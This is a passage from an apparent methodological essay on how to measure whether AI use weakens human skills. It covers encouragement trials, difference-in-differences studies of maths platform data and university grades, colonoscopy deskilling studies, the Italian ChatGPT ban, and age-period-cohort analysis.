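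−0.05 ÷ 2 = −0.025 standard deviations per weekly hour.

Contractor and Reyes used what economists call an instrumental-variable estimate. In their experiment, permission to use AI raised the share of students who used it from almost none to about 70%. They divided the 7.2-point gain from permission by roughly that share and got a gain of 10.4 points for students who used AI because they were allowed to.

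The estimate is valid only if the encouragement affects scores solely through AI use. Suppose the encouragement is a lesson on studying with a chatbot, and the lesson also teaches study habits that raise scores by 0.03 standard deviations. To produce the net fall of 0.05, the extra AI use must have lowered scores by 0.08, or 0.04 per weekly hour, but the researchers would still report an effect of −0.025. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the two effects always occur together. The researchers could prevent it by giving the other group an equally good lesson on study habits without the chatbot.

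The result applies only to people who changed their AI use because of the encouragement. People who would have used AI for 20 hours a week anyway contribute nothing to it, and nor do people who ignore the offer. Ten extra hours would not necessarily lower scores by 0.25 standard deviations, since the tenth hour may do more or less harm than the first.

These trials also have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 12,500 people. If the researchers have an earlier test score that correlates at 0.8 with the final one, about 4,500 are enough. If the encouragement added only half an hour of AI use a week, the expected difference would be a quarter as large and the trial would need 16 times as many people.

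### Objections to long trials

Participants drop out of long studies. Kirk and colleagues lost 11% of their daily users in four weeks, and a trial that kept losing people at that rate would have about 5% left after two years. Dropout usually slows down, but even a small amount can undo the benefit of randomising if different kinds of people leave each group (selective attrition). The best protection is to use tests that people would take anyway. Chen and colleagues had third-midterm scores for 148 of their 153 students because the exam was part of the course. Paying people also works, at least for a short time. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back.

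Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may not use a chatbot as they normally would. A control group doesn't solve this, because only the group using the chatbot has conversations to censor. An encouragement trial is less intrusive, since people keep their own tools and schedules, though researchers still have to measure how much people use those tools. It also helps not to advertise the subject. Contractor and Reyes recruited for "a study on learning" and didn't mention AI.

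Mitchell and colleagues also point out that volunteers for such studies are not typical of the population. The students in Contractor and Reyes' experiment had an average SAT score of 1386, and more than 80% of students at their college already used AI. Recruiting whole classes in ordinary schools would give a more representative sample. It would also capture some of the effects pupils have on one another, provided the lottery assigns whole classes or schools.

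It is harder to stop the control group from using AI. Chen and colleagues' course didn't restrict other tools outside exams, so students waiting for access could have used any chatbot for their homework. If 80% of the AI group and 40% of the control group use AI, the difference in scores will be only 40% of the true effect, and the trial will need about six times as many people to detect it. Dropping the people who broke the rules would make the groups less comparable, because those people aren't a random selection. Bastani and colleagues kept five class sessions in their assigned groups even though the sessions didn't go as planned, in some cases because laptops arrived late. The better correction is to divide the difference in scores by the difference in use, as in an encouragement trial.

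People may break the rules during the test as well. In Contractor and Reyes' first session, students with AI access used forbidden resources more often on the test that followed. The researchers estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the immediate gain. No student broke the rules a week later.

Another objection is that a test without AI gives only a static snapshot of what people have learned, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*. They plan to record pupil size and blood flow in the brain while 160 students write an essay with or without ChatGPT. These measurements could help explain a loss of skill, but a student who makes less effort on one essay hasn't necessarily become a worse writer. A long trial would therefore still need the unassisted test, and could add recordings like these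 for a small part of the sample.

Cohort researchers object most strongly that trials are too short. Trials can run longer if they give everyone AI and randomise how people use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four, steering learners towards doing more of the work themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. A school system could run such a trial for years, with half its schools using an assistant that requires an attempt before it helps. I expect parents would resist this far less than a ban, though the trial could not show how either group compares with pupils who never used AI.

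Researchers can also end the intervention after a year and keep testing people for ten. That would show whether a year of heavy use at 15 still has an effect at 25. It would not show the effect of ten years of heavy use, because both groups could use AI as they liked after the first year. To study differences in exposure that last ten years, researchers will probably have to rely on differences that arose outside experiments, such as those in the ten years of mathematics records used in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*.

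## The case for natural experiments

Most teenagers have already used a chatbot, so any cohort study or trial that starts now will lack data from before they did. Researchers who favour natural experiments point out that other people collected such data for their own purposes. Universities kept grades, hospitals logged procedures and software companies timed how long students spent on each maths problem, often for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers can use these records without recruiting participants or waiting ten years. The records also cover people who would never volunteer for a study.

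But the people in these records were not randomly assigned to use AI. ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, and much else changed in the same years. Analysts therefore look for places, people or kinds of task that AI affected to different degrees, and check whether their outcomes diverged afterwards.

### Difference-in-differences

The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The invented numbers below are shares of correct answers on a supervised maths test. When students practise at home, they can paste word problems into a chatbot but not graph problems.

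| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| Graph problems | 55% | 52% | −3 points |
| Gap | 5 points | 0 points | −5 points |

Scores on graph problems fell too, so something other than pasting must have affected both kinds of problem, perhaps a weaker intake of students. Subtracting that fall gives an estimated AI effect of −8 − (−3) = −5 points. The method only compares changes, so it doesn't matter that the word problems were easier to begin with.

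The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without AI, scores on word problems would also have fallen by three points. If they would have fallen by six for some other reason, the true effect is −2, but the method still gives −5. Analysts can check whether scores on the two kinds of problem moved together before 2022, but not whether they would have continued to do so without chatbots.

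The method can also miss real effects. If heavy AI use made students less persistent at all mathematics, their scores on graph problems would fall too, and the subtraction would remove that part of the harm from the estimate.

### Ten years of maths problems

The largest study of this kind is *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, by Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026). They used records from ALEKS, a maths platform that adapts to what each student seems to know. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The main dataset contains 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025, from Grade 5 (age ten or eleven) to college algebra.

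The researchers compared word problems, which a student can copy into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. One author sorted 100 problems by hand. A language model matched 86% of those labels and then sorted the rest.

Their regression for topic *j* in calendar quarter *q* is

*Y*(*j*,*q*) = *δ*(*j*) + *τ*(*q*) + *β* × Susceptible(*j*) × TimeAfter(*q*) + *u*(*j*,*q*).

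- *Y* is the average logarithm of the time students spent learning the topic. Logarithms turn differences into percentages.
- *δ* is a constant for each topic, which allows for some topics always taking longer than others.
- *τ* is a constant for each quarter. It removes anything that changed the time spent on all topics by the same percentage, such as a redesign of the platform.
- Susceptible is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems.
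- TimeAfter is 0 until ChatGPT's release and then rises by one each quarter.
- *β* is the extra change in word problems per quarter, which is the number the researchers want.
- *u* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

For college students, *β* was −0.0284. Since e^(−0.0284) is about 0.972, time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters this compounds to a fall of 26.9%.

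| Students | Change after eleven quarters | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (no detectable change) | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

This pattern is consistent with AI use, since older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots. But it does not show a clear, steady rise with age, because the intervals for high school and college overlap, as do those for Grade 5 and middle school.

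The percentages also depend on the assumption that the effect grew steadily. They are values from the end of a fitted line, not averages over the period. When Rismanchian and colleagues instead fitted a single step at ChatGPT's release, the falls were 10.0% for college and 13.9% for high school.

Parallel trends did not hold exactly for these two groups. Before ChatGPT, their time on word problems was already rising slightly relative to graph problems. Because this rise was in the opposite direction to the later fall, the researchers consider their estimates conservative, and adjusting for it increases the college figure to 35.8%. They admit that the earlier movements look partly cyclical and that, if so, extending them past 2022 is a strong assumption.

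Response times from a maths placement test are strong evidence that many students were using AI when nobody was watching. More than 400 US colleges use the test to assign new students to maths courses, and the data include 12.2 million response times from supervised (proctored) and unsupervised tests. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unproctored tests but did not change in proctored ones (interval −3.0% to +3.1%). If students had simply become faster readers or better at algebra, they should have been quicker in both settings.

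### From saved time to lost knowledge

Less time on a problem is not necessarily a loss. The evidence about knowledge comes from a much smaller part of the placement data, 6,698 proctored answers to 66 questions. The researchers used only questions that the platform had assigned at random, because it normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison.

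They fitted the same kind of equation to the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Over eleven quarters, the odds for word problems fell by 25% relative to those for graph problems.

If students originally got 60% of the word problems right, a 25% fall in their odds of a correct answer would lower that share by about seven percentage points, not 25. The original odds were 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5, and three-quarters of that is 1.125. Converting back gives 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 53%.

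The 95% confidence interval for the odds runs from 0.56 to 0.98 times their earlier level. With the same 60% baseline, that is a fall of between half a percentage point and 14 percentage points. The interval is so wide because each question has fewer than five answers per quarter on average. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a difference this large. It did so 5.6% of the time, or 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

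Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe any students using AI. The learning times and placement scores come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later forgot the material. They acknowledge both limits and add that placement scores partly reflect earlier schooling and familiarity with tests.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, it may not have weakened anyone's ability to learn. New students usually take a first placement test unproctored, practise on the platform and then retake the test, and the study uses scores from the second attempt. A student who uses a chatbot on the first test may get mixture problems right without knowing how to do them, and the platform may then give her less practice on them. If she then scores low on the second test, using AI will have harmed her, but a better first test could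 largely prevent that.

### Weaker reading as a rival explanation

Word problems involve more reading than graph problems. If students' reading has declined since the pandemic, their scores on word problems could fall relative to graph problems even if AI had no effect. The term *τ* wouldn't remove this difference, because it only removes changes that affect both kinds of problem equally.

Pandemic school closures are hard to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. The data on correct answers begin in the third quarter of 2020, so they include nothing from before the pandemic. A typical student who entered college in 2021 was in Grade 11 when schools closed, while one who entered in 2025 was in Grade 7. If closures did more damage to younger pupils' reading, each new intake would do slightly worse on word problems, producing the same gradual decline that the researchers attribute to the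 spread of AI.

Their only check for the pandemic was to drop the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021, which barely changed the estimate. This removes tests that students took during the disruption, but not later tests by students whose schooling it had interrupted. The researchers also tried false start dates before ChatGPT and found no effect. Two of those dates, in 2018 and 2019, fall before the data on correct answers begin, so they are not separate checks on this result.

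Rismanchian and colleagues rely most on a contrast with unproctored tests, where the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% relative to graph problems. They argue that no change in the students, the curriculum or the platform could lower scores on proctored tests while raising them on unproctored ones.

That argument isn't convincing, because the two changes could have different causes. With the same 60% baseline, the unproctored rise is about 14 points. Suppose weaker reading lowers scores by seven points in both settings, and using chatbots during unproctored tests raises scores there by 21. Proctored scores then fall by seven and unproctored scores rise by 14, as in the study, even though AI has not harmed learning. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during tests, but almost no evidence about why proctored scores fell.

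The proctored response times are more helpful. Weaker readers would probably take longer over a word problem, and the times didn't change. But some weak readers may give up early instead, so the unchanged times don't rule out a decline in reading.

A better test would add problems that are easy to paste but need little reading, such as an equation to solve for *x*. Scores on these should fall too if AI is responsible. If reading is responsible, they should stay about the same, and the longest word problems should show the largest losses. The platform's owners could probably run this comparison on their existing records.

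For now, AI use during practice is a plausible cause of the fall, partly because this explanation agrees with the randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and repeating the study with newer data will be harder because AI systems that can read images and control a browser are making graph problems less resistant to AI use.

### Grades and the pandemic years

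Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, accounted for the pandemic more thoroughly. They had records of 138,386 students at a US university from 2016 to 2025. They calculated how much of each course's final grade came from unsupervised work, such as essays and problem sets. If students were using AI to do this work, grades should have risen most in the courses where it counted for the largest share of the grade.

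The study classified each course by its 2019 syllabus because an instructor who responded to ChatGPT by bringing back closed-book exams would otherwise have moved the course from one comparison group to the other.

The pandemic had also changed these courses, and nobody knew how much of that change had worn off by 2023. The researchers therefore estimated one effect for the pandemic years, *β*₂, and one for the years after ChatGPT, *β*₁, both relative to 2016 to 2019. If a share *λ* of the pandemic effect persisted, the effect of AI is

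*β*₁ − *λ* × *β*₂.

Suppose grades in essay-heavy courses, relative to other courses, were 0.05 points lower during the pandemic and 0.02 points higher after ChatGPT's release. Then AI raised grades by 0.02 points if the pandemic effect had vanished (*λ* = 0), and by 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 points if all of it persisted (*λ* = 1).

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues draw conclusions only when both extremes agree. The extremes disagreed on grades, with an estimate indistinguishable from zero in one case and small but positive in the other. The data rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B- to a B. Earlier studies of an Israeli and a Texan university reported that grades rose in exposed courses. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that most of the differences between those estimates and their own could be due to chance, and that the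 Israeli result disappeared in the strictest versions of the analysis.

The same calculation would work for ALEKS learning times, which go back to 2015, but not for the proctored answers.

Grades are of limited use here because many measure how well students perform with AI assistance. A more useful analysis would follow students from an introductory course with a lot of homework into a later course with closed-book exams, and compare those who took the introductory course before 2022 with those who took it after.

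### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence on adults who already have a skill, rather than students still learning maths, comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). A later review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found no other study with direct evidence that AI had weakened clinicians' unassisted skill.

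During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were in a trial where the date determined whether the system was on or off, so the doctors still did some procedures without it and couldn't choose which ones.

Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted procedures from about three months before the introduction of AI with those from about three months after it. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging 27.6 years of practice. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

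The trial's dates determined which procedures used AI after its introduction, but procedures were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after. The study has only the top row of the first table, with no comparison group of centres that never got AI, so any other change in those months could explain a difference between the two periods.

At least one large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, counting those done both with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could have missed more growths.

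The patients may have differed too. More of the later ones were men, who tend to have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After adjusting for sex and age, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detection. The reason for the procedure was missing in 37% of cases, though, so they couldn't fully adjust for it.

The procedures that did use AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Trials usually find that these systems raise detection. A busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas could explain why the rate was lower both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead favor the explanation that AI had weakened the doctors' own detection, which made AI assistance look useful by comparison.

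Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 points. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per procedure did not change.

Critics also question whether a real fall would mean lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter that doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the examination. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials.

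*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The outcome was whether the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

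The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, but their patients in the last phase were older and had different complaints. After adjustment, the difference between their rates before and after AI almost disappeared.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A temporary slackening that ends when doctors stop using AI would explain both results. In the formula from the first section, this would be a loss with *r* close to zero.

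Both results could also be due to chance. The Norwegian interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues lasted longer. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' unassisted detection did not decline during three years of AI use, and doctors with high detection rates at the start improved. The study took place at a single centre, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI. Over three years, doctors could also have improved for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

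Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss among experienced endoscopists unlikely. They don't settle whether doctors who still use AI on some days pay less attention on days without it, and they don't test trainees who have used AI since their first procedure.

### Bans, outages and staggered licences

Sudden changes in access to AI give analysts a clearer comparison than its gradual spread does. Parikh and colleagues suggest using new regulations and changes to a platform's safety filters as natural experiments. An update that made a popular chatbot give students hints by default would be especially useful for studying cognition.

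The best-studied ban is Italy's, which made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used difference-in-differences to measure the ban's effect on programmers. Overall, the ban did not significantly change the quantity or quality of code that Italian programmers produced, though they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more, with the effect peaking two days after the ban.

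*Beyond Code* (2025), which also studied software developers during the ban, found that searches for "VPN" rose while it lasted. A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country, so some Italians probably kept their access. That would dilute the measured effect, as happens when people in a trial's control group use AI.

Neither study measured lasting skill. People had been using ChatGPT for only about four months when the ban began, so they had little time to lose any skills. A similar ban today would affect people who have used ChatGPT for years. But if their output fell sharply, analysts would still have to separate the effect of losing a useful tool from a loss of ability, for example by comparing their work during the ban with their work from before 2022.

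Outages are shorter, and they are almost random because nobody can plan around them. A few hours without a chatbot may change how a student learns the topic she is practising that evening, though they won't restore or destroy a skill. Researchers could match outage times to homework records and check whether students later did better on closed-book exam questions about the topics they had practised during an outage. Each outage would affect only a few topics, so the study would need many schools and probably several outages. Students who switched to another company's chatbot would dilute the effect, much as VPN users did in Italy.

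Staggered licences are the most promising source of evidence on effects that take years to appear. School districts and employers often buy AI for some sites before others, which resembles the staggered trial from the previous section but can involve far more people. A study of a district with dozens of schools could therefore detect much smaller effects. The main danger is that the first schools to get AI may be richer or already improving, so researchers need several years of earlier scores to check that these schools and the later ones were on parallel trends.

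The US Veterans Health Administration avoided this danger by choosing sites at random. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that 42 facilities got AI for colonoscopy and 97 others served as controls, with more than 334,000 procedures in total, and that doctors found more adenomas with AI. If the AI facilities switched the devices off for a few weeks, the same records could show how well those doctors do without AI, this time with a proper comparison group.

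Accumulating effects create a further problem for staggered designs. Suppose each year of AI use permanently lowers pupils' scores by one point. School A starts in 2026 and School B in 2027. In 2027 scores fall by one point at both schools, so an analyst who uses School A as the comparison will conclude that AI had no effect on School B. The right comparison is with schools that don't have AI yet, which is possible only until the last school gets it. A district that equips its last school three years after its first can provide at most three years of clean comparison.

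## Whether an AI effect can be separated from age, period and birth cohort

Once every school and office has AI, researchers can no longer compare places with and without it, but they can still study the test scores of whole populations. National surveys have tested memory, vocabulary and reasoning for decades, and analysts hope to find AI's effect in a change in the direction of scores after 2022. But scores also change as people age, because of other events of the period, and from one birth cohort to the next, and these effects are hard to tell apart.

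Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, use vocabulary as an example. People pick up words through early adulthood and may lose some in old age, which is an age effect. Radio, television and the internet may have led people of all ages to read less, which would be a period effect (one that depends on the calendar year). People born later stayed in education longer, which produces a birth-cohort effect. Age, period and cohort are stand-ins for underlying causes like these.

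AI could produce both a period effect and a birth-cohort effect. If people of every age write less because a chatbot drafts their letters, their scores will show a period effect. If the main harm is that children never learn to write, it may last for life among people born in 2015, for example, and will be a birth-cohort effect. Separating the two would give analysts a better idea of whether to worry about AI use in offices or in schools.

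### Three unknown slopes, two known sums

The year in which people take a test equals their age plus their year of birth. Suppose that scores change in a straight line with all three, by *a* points per year of age, *p* per calendar year and *b* per year of birth:

score = constant + *a* × age + *p* × period + *b* × birth year.

Replacing period with age + birth year gives

score = constant + (*a* + *p*) × age + (*b* + *p*) × birth year.

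The identification problem is therefore that a survey can show the sums *a* + *p* and *b* + *p*, but not *a*, *p* or *b* separately. In *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, Fosse (2023) calls *a* + *p* life-cycle change, because it is the change in a group of people as they grow older, and *b* + *p* social change, because it compares people of the same age at different dates.

In the invented scores below, *a* + *p* is −0.3 points a year and *b* + *p* is −0.1.

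| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Age 50 | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| Age 60 | 96 | 95 | 94 |

At least three stories fit these scores.

| Story | Age slope | Period slope | Birth-cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses a little each calendar year | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Each birth cohort starts a little lower | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Everyone gains each calendar year, but other losses hide it | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

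People born in 1985 score 100 at age 40 and 97 at age 50. In the first row, ageing over those ten years lowers their score by two points and the change in calendar year lowers it by one. In the second, ageing accounts for all three points. In the third, ageing lowers the score by five points and the change in calendar year raises it by two. All three rows also fit every other score in the table. If AI were the only thing that changed from year to year, it would lower scores in the first row, have no effect in the second and raise them in the third.

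Testing more people would only measure the two sums more precisely. Analysts can add any amount to both the age and birth-cohort slopes, and subtract the same amount from the period slope, without changing any predicted score. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (Gelman, 2008) gives an example from US politics. Suppose that support for the Democrats rises by 1% each calendar year, that people become 1% more Republican with each year of age, and that each birth cohort is 1% more Republican than the one born a year earlier. These trends cancel exactly, so no survey could detect them.

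### Cross-sections, panels and sequential designs

A cross-sectional survey tests people of different ages in one year. In the 2025 column, scores fall by two points for every ten years of age. Older people were also born earlier, so this fall of 0.2 points a year is the age slope minus the birth-cohort slope. A panel follows the same people over time. The scores of those born in 1985 are on the diagonal and fall from 100 to 97 to 94. This loss of 0.3 points a year is the age slope plus the period slope. Fosse and Winship warn that researchers may wrongly believe that panel data avoid the identification problem.

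The psychologist K. Warner Schaie developed sequential designs, which follow several birth cohorts and recruit new people of the same ages at later dates. *Cohort Differences in Cognitive Aging in the Longitudinal Aging Study Amsterdam* (Brailean, Huisman and colleagues, 2016) used this kind of data to compare 705 people born between 1920 and 1930 with 646 born between 1931 and 1941. Both groups were 65 to 75 at their first test and were followed for six years. The later-born group started with better reasoning and processing speed. But it reached those ages about eleven years after the earlier group, so the difference combines birth-cohort and period effects.

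An accelerated design saves time by following several age groups at once. Researchers might recruit children aged 10, 13 and 16 in 2027, follow each group for three years, and join the results into one curve from age 10 to 19. To check the joins, they can compare the youngest group's scores at age 13, in 2030, with those of the children who were 13 in 2027. Equal scores would show only that *b* + *p* is zero, not that each is zero. For example, scores would also be equal if they rose by 0.1 points per calendar year and fell by 0.1 per birth cohort.

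This design has a further weakness for studying AI, because it shortens the study without giving anyone more years of AI use. The 19-year-olds of 2030 were about 11 when ChatGPT appeared, while the ten-year-olds of 2027 were about five. Joining the two groups' results into one curve assumes that the younger group will turn out like the older one, even though the younger group could use AI throughout their schooling.

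Sequential designs are still worth the trouble. They measure both sums, and they can show whether later birth cohorts decline more slowly instead of merely starting higher. New recruits can also help show how much of a panel's improvement comes from having taken the test before. Researchers can't do any of this with a single panel.

### Why bends are easier than slopes

The identification problem affects only straight-line trends. If the effects of age, period and birth cohort add together, researchers can estimate bends and sudden breaks in them without further assumptions.

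Suppose the period slope drops by 0.5 points a year in 2022. An analyst can tilt the period line up or down and adjust the other two slopes to compensate, but this changes the period slope by the same amount before and after 2022, so the drop is still 0.5. The starting slope remains unknown. The slope may have gone from 0 to −0.5, or from +0.7 to +0.2, in which case people still gain each year, but more slowly.

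Analysts can also tell a period bend from a birth-cohort bend. A period bend appears at every age in the same year, whereas a birth-cohort bend appears in people born around one date and shows up at later ages as they grow older.

Reynolds, in *The Broad Decline in Health and Human Capital of Americans*, found that education, men's wages, the birth weight of women's babies and death rates all worsened, relative to their earlier trends, for Americans born after about 1947. Median wages for men born in 1965 were about a quarter lower than they would have been if the trend for men born from 1930 to 1947 had continued. Reynolds argues that the same decline contributed to the fall in US test scores in the 1960s and 1970s.

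A rival cause would have to affect the same people repeatedly as they aged, so an accident of timing is unlikely. Reynolds has many birth cohorts on either side of the break and several outcomes that moved together, but still has not found what caused it. Analysts looking for an effect of AI have only about four years of data since ChatGPT's release.

### General-purpose estimators and their critics

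Many researchers want a separate estimate for each slope anyway. In the 1970s and 1980s, they usually got one by assuming that two neighbouring groups were equal. A study of tuberculosis, for instance, treated ages 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 as having the same risk. This assumption fixes the slopes for age, period and cohort, and a small error in it can change all three a lot. Researchers who chose a different pair of groups could fit the data equally well and reach different conclusions.

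Yang, Land, Fu and their colleagues proposed general-purpose methods that don't depend on such choices. Their intrinsic estimator selects the solution with the smallest sum of squared effects from all those that fit equally well. The argument for it is that everyone who follows the standard procedure on the same data gets the same answer, and that this answer varies less from sample to sample than those of rival estimators that use the same coding.

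A simplified version of the rule illustrates the critics' concern that its estimates depend on the length of the survey. This version chooses the slopes that give the smallest sum of squared effects across every age, year and birth cohort. Applied to the slopes from the example, with ten single-year ages and ten survey years (and so 19 birth cohorts), it gives about −0.19 for age, −0.11 for period and +0.01 for birth cohort. With only five survey years of the same population, it gives −0.15, −0.15 and +0.05.

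The birth-cohort slope ends up near zero because there are more birth cohorts than ages or years. The oldest and youngest cohorts are far from the middle, so even a small slope adds a lot to the total. If AI in schools made each birth cohort start lower than the one before, this rule would count most of the decline as a period effect.

Yang and Land also proposed a hierarchical model, which treats survey years and birth cohorts as groups that people belong to, much as pupils belong to schools. Statistical software fits the model without an error, and some users concluded that it had solved the problem. Bell and Jones showed that its results depend on how many ages, years and birth cohorts the data contain, and O'Brien suspected that it pushes some slopes towards zero. Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, then proved that if researchers treat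 only one of the three effects as groups, the model sets that effect's slope to exactly zero. If they treat two as groups, the hidden constraint depends on the size of the bends in the data, which are unrelated to the slopes.

Luo and Hodges also fitted six versions of the model to what 54,674 Americans said about their happiness between 1974 and 2014. Three versions showed a recent fall in happiness and little difference between birth cohorts. The other three showed no change over the years and less happiness among later-born people. The versions differed only in which effects the researchers treated as groups.

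Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, created 13 artificial populations, each with a different combination of known age, period and cohort slopes. A hierarchical-type model and a model closely related to the intrinsic estimator each recovered the true slopes in four populations. A third model, which assumes that neighbouring ages, years and birth cohorts are similar, recovered them in ten. In the failures, the estimated birth-cohort slope was close to zero. A researcher with real data doesn't know the true slopes, and so can't tell whether even the third model has recovered them.

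Researchers still use these methods despite the criticism. *Spatial-temporal characteristics and prediction of ischemic heart disease burden*, a 2025 study from China, describes the intrinsic estimator as giving unbiased estimates without external assumptions. The estimates are unbiased only in the sense that, over many samples, they average out to what the estimator would give for the whole population, which can be far from the true slopes. *Burden of cancer attributable to occupational asbestos exposure in the Americas, 1990–2023* is more careful, limiting its analysis to combinations of slopes and to bends, and noting that anything further depends on the constraints.

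I find the critics convincing. If a method can separate a classroom effect from a calendar-year effect only by relying on a hidden assumption, researchers should not use it to decide whether AI has harmed a generation.

### Bounds and measured causes

Gelman agrees that there is no general solution but points out that some solutions make more sense than others. The three cancelling political trends fit the data perfectly, yet few people would believe in them. Fosse and Winship build on this idea by asking researchers to state what they are willing to assume and then report every solution consistent with those assumptions.

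In the worked example, suppose earlier research puts the age slope between −0.3 and −0.2 points a year. The age and period slopes add up to −0.3, so the period slope must lie between −0.1 and 0. The birth-cohort and period slopes add up to −0.1, so the birth-cohort slope must also lie between −0.1 and 0. The period effect could then be a decline or zero, but not the gain described in the third story.

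Even without any assumption, the sums exclude some stories. The birth-cohort and period slopes can't both be positive if they add up to −0.1.

The weak point of this approach is the age slope, because a slope estimated from an older panel already includes whatever period trend affected that panel. Researchers could use slopes from several countries and decades with different histories, which would give a wider but more believable range.

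Fosse and Winship applied this approach to vocabulary, using a ten-word quiz from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. They included only US-born white men aged 30 or over. In their model's units, the age and period slopes added up to −0.122, and the birth-cohort and period slopes to +0.384. The table shows how assumptions narrow the possible values of the three slopes.

| Assumptions | Age slope | Period slope | Birth-cohort slope |
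|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary does not shrink with age on average | 0 or more | −0.122 or less | 0.506 or more |
| The same, and the birth-cohort slope is at most 0.888 | 0 to 0.382 | −0.504 to −0.122 | 0.506 to 0.888 |

The upper limit of 0.888 comes from a model in which longer education explains why later-born people know more words. Fosse and Winship treat it as a maximum because later-born people also read fewer newspapers and watched more television, which probably lowered their vocabulary scores.

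The main conclusion, that later-born men know more words, is robust because it would fail only if vocabulary shrank with age by more than 0.506 on average. The conclusion that calendar years lowered scores is much weaker. If vocabulary shrank with age by only 0.2, the period slope would be about +0.08 instead of negative. This is discouraging for studies of AI, because an analyst would probably care most about the period slope.

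Researchers can also replace the calendar year with measures of whatever they think made the years different. One study of women's employment used the unemployment rate. In a study of political alienation, Winship and Harding extended the idea to several causes, including unemployment, education, church attendance and the Watergate scandal. They showed that researchers can estimate the total effects of age, period and birth cohort if, for just one of the three, they measure every cause through which it acts.

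The obvious measure for AI is the share of people who use it. If that share rises in a straight line, it tracks the calendar year exactly, and the identification problem returns. If adoption speeds up and then levels off, the curve can help separate the effects, but the estimate then depends entirely on the curve's shape.

Researchers would also have to measure everything else that changed, such as phone use and school funding. They can then test whether the causes they measured explain every bend in the period effect. But a model can pass this test and still be wrong, because an omitted cause that changed steadily leaves no bend.

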